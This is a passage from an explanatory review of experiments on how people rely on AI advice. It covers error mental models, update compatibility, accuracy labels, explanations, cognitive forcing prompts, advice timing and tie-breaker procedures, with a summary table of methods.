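Because the trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, it is also hard to tell how much harm the flawed advice did. ChatGPT's correct suggestions probably raised the scores of the group that received them, so part of the gap may be help that the other group missed. The trial would have needed a group without AI to show whether flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. The *To Tell the Truth* experiment allowed this kind of comparison because it recorded people's first guesses, and the worst adviser did lower their accuracy.

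The doctors had no obvious way to know that half of their cases would come with bad advice. A doctor who had found ChatGPT reliable before would have had good reason to believe it. Being able to recognise which suggestions were wrong could have protected the doctors, but a general belief about ChatGPT's accuracy would not have given them that ability.

### Knowing where a system fails

Users can gain this ability by learning what kinds of case a system gets wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its user is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. If the system's errors are random, the user can do no better than accept every recommendation and be right 80% of the time. Suppose instead there are five equally common kinds of case, A to E, and the system is always right on A to D and always wrong on E. A user who knows this can follow the system on A to D and use their own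 judgement on E, for a total accuracy of 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%.

A false belief about where the system's errors lie can be worse than no belief at all. A user who wrongly thinks the system fails on A gets 14 percentage points from A (0.2 × 70%), 60 from B, C and D, and none from E, for a total score of 74%. This is 6 points less than they would get by accepting every recommendation, even if they know that the system is 80% accurate overall.

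*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how people form such beliefs. Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to compute the correct answer, but this earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

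Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. They saw the result after every round. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and stopped trusting it on those too. After another mistake, the worker seemed to realise that Marvin failed on all small circles and made the best choice from then on.

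Bansal and colleagues varied how complicated the AI's errors were. Workers earned more when one rule described the errors, such as "red and square", than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Systems with the same accuracy could therefore lead to different joint results.

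How reliably the rule predicted errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and was always right on the others, workers improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%.

The payments may explain some of that failure. When Marvin had a 15% chance of error on the remaining objects, accepting its verdict on them earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it never failed on them. Workers who avoided those verdicts therefore gave up little money and had less reason to learn. Each group also had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have made learning look easier than it is for most people.

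Outside the game, users rarely get such quick feedback, and the AI's errors are rarely so simple. But users have some knowledge of their own, which the game excluded. A dermatologist who sees that a photograph is blurred may suspect the AI's rating of it without having learned from the AI's past mistakes.

### When an update makes old beliefs wrong

What users learn about a system's errors can become false when the developer replaces the system with a new version. Suppose a new version of the system in the earlier example is right on all cases of kind E but wrong on half the cases of kind A. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The table shows what happens if the user doesn't find out what has changed.

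| Version | AI's accuracy alone | Where the user relies on their own judgement | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | kind E | 94% |
| New, with the old beliefs | 90% | kind E | 84% |
| New, with true beliefs | 90% | kind A | 94% |

The better AI lowers joint accuracy by 10 points. The user keeps checking cases that no longer need it and accepts the new version's errors on cases the old version always got right. Telling the user that accuracy has risen to 90% would not help, and might lead them to check even less.

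Earlier experiments by Bansal's group on the same game platform found that an update can hurt joint performance even though the new AI is more accurate, if it introduces errors where people had learned to trust the old one. The group measures an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For example, if the old version was right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is still right on 70 of those 80, compatibility is 87.5%.

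Developers who look only at accuracy will not notice the problem. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested updates to systems for three kinds of high-stakes decision and found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Retraining with a penalty for new errors improved compatibility, but greater compatibility could mean a smaller gain in accuracy. Whether the smaller gain is worth accepting depends on how much users have learned about the old version. Someone who accepted all of its advice has no useful beliefs about it to lose and would benefit from the more accurate system.

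## Ways to make reliance match accuracy

The right remedy depends on the kind of mistake a user makes. Correcting a user's general belief about a system mostly changes response bias, the overall tendency to follow its advice. Explanations, prompts to think and estimates for single cases are meant to improve discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Researchers have also tried changing the procedure so that the final decision depends less on how a person reacts to advice.

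### Correcting a general belief

#### Accuracy labels

The easiest remedy is to tell users how accurate the system is. In the *To Tell the Truth* experiment, this information made people follow weak advisers less.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing an AI system's accuracy label without changing the system. Their 94 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. A single system, about 93% accurate, supplied all the AI verdicts. The researchers labelled it 95% accurate in one block of 48 pairs and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in a third. In a fourth block, participants worked without AI.

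Participants were less accurate under the 70% label than under the 95% label when the AI was right, but more accurate when it was wrong. The coefficients of the researchers' model imply that the 70% label lowered a typical participant's accuracy on a typical pair from about 95% to 94% when the AI was right, and raised it from about 73% to 79% when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 93% of pairs, the small loss on those slightly outweighed the larger gain on the rest, but overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two labels. Participants did just as well with no figure as with the 95% label.

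The lower figure seems to have shifted people's response bias, but developers can't count on a low figure to do even that. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier study in which showing any accuracy figure, even 50% on yes/no questions, made people rely on an AI more.

#### Accuracy for each type of case

Developers can also state a system's accuracy for each type of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this in the previous section's experiment on hotel reviews and birds, which also had a satellite image task. The 225 participants worked without AI, with an AI that the researchers said was 90% accurate, or with the same AI and descriptions of its weak spots.

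Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one set of five and 20% of another. These two sets contained cases such as very short reviews or pictures of two similar woodpeckers. On these ten cases, the third group of participants also saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People who saw the descriptions did better than people without AI on the review and bird tasks. On satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time, the two groups did not detectably differ. The descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with having the AI without them.

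The warnings helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell them apart without AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and did well again when they also saw the warning. With hotel reviews, the warnings made no detectable difference on the cases they described. People who saw the warnings did better than people working alone mainly on ordinary reviews, where they relied on the AI more.

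Participants could have used the warnings about reviews much better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right on 20% of one type of review, the opposite of its verdict is right on 80%. Someone who accepted the AI's verdicts on ordinary reviews and reversed them on both types where it was weak would have scored 87%, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Participants had to work this out themselves from the sentence on the screen, and a plainer instruction might have helped more.

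The method depends on developers knowing where their system fails. They need to test enough cases of each type to measure the system's accuracy on that type, and they have to measure it again after every update.

#### Practice with feedback

Practice can teach users what a label would tell them, as feedback did in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments.

Practice cases in staff training have to include the AI system's errors. In an earlier face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants received feedback during a round in which the AI was always right. They then relied on it more, and made more mistakes once it started giving wrong advice. A training course that shows only a system's correct answers could have the same effect on new staff.

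### Helping users spot wrong answers

#### Explanations and evidence

On average, explanations don't seem to improve discrimination between good and bad advice, though they could by exposing bad reasoning. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of advice with explanations or similar additions, covering about 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or response bias.

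*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If an explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, it saves no effort, and people keep accepting the answer unchecked. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when they make checking easier. By the same reasoning, people should check more when more is at stake, which fits the film quiz, where paying people for right answers raised accuracy.

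Newer experiments support this account. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first study, 27 people worked on puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% when they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

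Explanations helped a great deal on the logic questions. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six. The table shows how often they chose the AI's answer when it was right, how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
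|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations added 24 points to accuracy. About 16 came from people accepting more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI more often. People still failed to correct over half of its errors.

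The two tasks probably differ in how easily people can check an explanation. A reader can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, but may have to solve a visual puzzle again to check an explanation of its pattern. However, each version of the logic test had only 20 participants. The puzzles also used older AI models, so better explanations in the logic test may account for some of the difference.

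*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions after reading a chatbot's reply. Links to sources, which help people check facts, made participants rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. When the reply was right and had no sources, an explanation raised agreement with it from 67% to 78%.

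In a smaller study in the same paper, people reached the right answer on 11 occasions when ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources on 7 of these. But on 4 of the 30 occasions when people checked, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Explanations may also suit some users better than others. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when a user's trust is low. This might reduce underreliance without encouraging users who already accept too many recommendations to accept more.

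#### Prompts to think first

People can only benefit from an explanation if they think about it. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make users think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them click to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. For comparison, people also did the task without AI or with designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

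The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. When it picked the wrong one, people using the forcing designs followed it in 48% of cases and found the right ingredient in 27%. With the ordinary designs, they followed it in 64% and found the right ingredient in 8%. People without AI found it in 49%, so wrong advice did a lot of harm even with the forcing designs.

Across all meals, however, the forcing designs made no detectable difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient in 57% of meals with them and 56% without. These averages imply that the designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs reduced overreliance but also made people miss some good advice. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. With a less accurate AI, the designs might have improved overall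 accuracy.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but did not like or trust them significantly less, despite the common objection that users dislike designs that demand effort. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users what they like may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

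The benefit might also fade. The session took about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would still stop to think after months of daily use.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer work. The 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks, some containing deliberate errors. One group saw a prompt to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second saw a prompt asking what would happen if a step changed, a third saw both prompts, and a fourth saw neither.

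The experiment doesn't establish that either the assumptions prompt or the "what if" prompt helps, although the paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. People who saw the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but only the difference from the "what if" group was significant, not the difference from the group with no prompt. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate judgements than no prompt. Users found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although people who saw it accepted the highest number of flawed drafts.

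#### Estimating who is likelier to be right

Prompts leave users to judge whether they know better than the AI, and many overrate themselves. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate whether the user or the AI was more likely to be right. Participants used details such as a person's education and job to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers estimated each user's chance of being right in four steps:

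1. The user judged a small number of cases.
2. Software inferred the rules that the user seemed to follow.
3. The user corrected these rules.
4. The software applied the rules to similar cases with known answers, and calculated how often they gave the right one.

For each new case, the system compared this estimate of the user's chance of being right with the AI's confidence. One design showed users both numbers. A second asked users to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation when they were more likely than the AI to be right. A third withheld the recommendation in those cases. The table gives the results for 289 people working with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

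| Design | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| User answers first when likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation withheld when the user is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

People who saw only the AI's confidence were no more accurate than unaided people. Seeing it made them agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People were more accurate with all three designs that used the estimates, but the improvement over showing confidence alone was statistically significant only for the design that asked users to answer first (p = 0.027). The other two narrowly missed significance.

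Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong advice. Withholding recommendations reduced agreement with the AI's errors most clearly, but it also kept some correct advice from users. People could ignore the numbers when they were displayed, and a quarter of those who saw both estimates said they did. Some doubted that software could judge their ability. The method also requires a set of solved cases and some work from each user before it can start.

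*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents software that decides when to show AI advice without needing a study of each user. The software learns from past cases that some people judged with AI advice and others without. It estimates how much advice would reduce the chance of error on a new case, and shows the advice only if the expected benefit is large enough. Showing less advice can be better, since people in the paper's data on spotting fraudulent emails were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it.

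In two experiments with 545 people in total, the researchers compared letting the software choose which items to give advice on with letting users ask for it. Each person classified 20 items and could see advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. On blurred or noisy photographs, accuracy was 80% when the software chose and 77% when users did. On emails, it was 82% and 83% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

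The software's advantage may have disappeared on emails because people followed only 85% of the unrequested advice it showed them, compared with 96% of the advice they requested. Accuracy would have been 85% if the AI's answer had counted as final whenever the software showed it. People who ask for help are probably less sure of their own answer, so this difference in how often people followed advice doesn't necessarily mean that users resent unrequested advice. But showing advice at the right moment is not enough if people then reject it.

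### Changing when people see advice

A simpler way to limit advice is to show it only when users ask for it, or only after they have answered. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using an AI that was right on 92.5% of face pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people worked partly with advice shown from the start and partly with advice they had to request. They requested it on 26.5% of pairs. They followed requested advice more than advice that appeared automatically, so wrong advice still misled them. On pairs where they didn't request advice, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made more of their own. These effects balanced out, and overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two arrangements.

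In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could request a score showing the AI's rating of how similar the faces were. They requested it on about 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict. When the AI was right, they did worse on the pairs where they requested the score than on the others. Seeing the score did not remove their doubts about these correct verdicts.

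The third experiment, with 86 people, compared showing the AI's advice from the start with showing it only if the user's first answer disagreed with the AI's. Users were about 92.3% accurate when they saw the advice from the start and 93.2% accurate when they saw it only after disagreeing, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone was 92.5% accurate.

If people see the AI's advice only after they disagree with it, nothing warns them when they and the AI make the same mistake. This happened on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Kokje and colleagues point out that, with these shared errors excluded, people did better with advice after disagreement than with advice from the start. But that comparison is unfair, because people who saw the advice from the start would have made many of the same mistakes alone, and those mistakes still count in their results.

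Of all the pairs the AI got wrong, people ended up with its answer on 38% when its advice appeared only after they disagreed with it, and on 28% when the advice appeared from the start. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers when the advice came after disagreement. Answering first therefore seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI here, not more critical of it. Perhaps they took a message that appeared only when they disagreed as a sign that they had made a mistake, even though the instructions said the AI could be wrong.

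Timing also matters when people form opinions instead of answering questions that have right or wrong answers. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people rated four Amazon products after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. The researchers varied which came first, and whether each was positive or negative.

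The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, and when they conflicted with the summary, people moved more towards the reviews. Many shopping sites and search engines put the summary first, where it has the most influence, and some users never read further.

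Participants were often unaware of this influence. In about 28% of cases, the summary changed their view more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite happened in only about 5%. Telling such users to trust AI less might not help, because they already think they discount it. Putting the summary after the reviews would reduce its influence but remove most of its convenience. The experiment can't show which order leads to better purchases, because it measured participants' opinions but not whether those opinions were accurate.

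### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

All these methods still require one person to weigh an AI's answer against their own. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody does so. One person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen any advice decides.

If both people are right with probability pH, the AI is right with probability pA, and their errors are independent, then on yes/no questions

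accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the tie-breaker picks the right side. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, the final accuracy is 85%, and 36% of cases need a tie-breaker. The cautious user in the previous section reached only 77% with the same AI.

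Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on the ten datasets from the previous section. They combined people's unaided answers in every possible pair and compared the results with those of people who had received advice. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

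The benefit came from accepting more correct AI answers. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases, while people who received advice adopted it in 34%. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

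At these rates, tie-breakers turn about 15 wrong first answers into right ones and about 7 right ones into wrong ones in every 100 cases, a net gain of 8. Accepting the AI's answer every time it disagrees gives the same net gain, so on average the procedure does about as well as the AI alone. It is most appealing where law or custom requires a person to approve each decision, or where nobody knows in advance whether the AI or the people are more accurate. It is a poor choice where the AI's errors are much more harmful than its users' errors, because it lets more of the AI's errors through.

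Explanations did not usually close the gap. The tie-breaker procedure clearly beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, did about equally well in two and did worse in three. Those three involved judging hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second opinion was close to chance. The tie-breaker's accuracy therefore matters. For the weakest third of decision-makers, the procedure beat advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but was about 1 point worse when the tie-breaker was also weak. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for settling disagreements.

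The tie-breaker procedure has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human work. A fairer test would give people with advice a second opinion as well. Berger and colleagues also recombined existing answers instead of running the procedure live. Real tie-breakers would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might change how they judge the case. But the procedure doesn't depend on users staying alert to an AI's mistakes, so its benefit may be less likely to fade than a prompt's. It also keeps people practising the task without help.

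### Matching the method to the problem

The table lists the methods with at least some experimental support for each problem.

| Problem | Method | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief too high | State the true accuracy | People followed weak advisers less in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment | People may also reject more right advice |
| Belief too high | Practice with feedback | People learned to follow unreliable chatbots less | Needs known answers, and practice cases that include errors |
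| Belief too high | Make people think before accepting advice | Following of wrong advice fell from 64% to 48% in the study by Buçinca and colleagues | No overall gain when the AI was right 75% of the time |
| Belief too low | State the true accuracy, if it is high | People made better use of right advice under a 95% label than a 70% label in the study by Kokje and colleagues | Wrong advice does more harm |
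| Belief too low, or poor discrimination | Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Gain of 4.45 points over advice in the analysis by Berger and colleagues | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and worse results when the AI is wrong |
| Poor discrimination | State accuracy for each type of case | People avoided the AI's errors on woodpeckers in the study by Cabrera and colleagues | Developers must know where the system fails, and the effect varied by task |
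| Poor discrimination | Explanations that people can check | Accuracy on logic questions rose from 48.5% to 72.5% in the study by Cohen and colleagues | No gain on visual puzzles, where confidence rose anyway |
| Poor discrimination | Estimate who is likelier to be right, and let users answer first when they are | Accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 72.0% for AI confidence alone, in the study by Ma and colleagues | Needs solved cases and data on each user |
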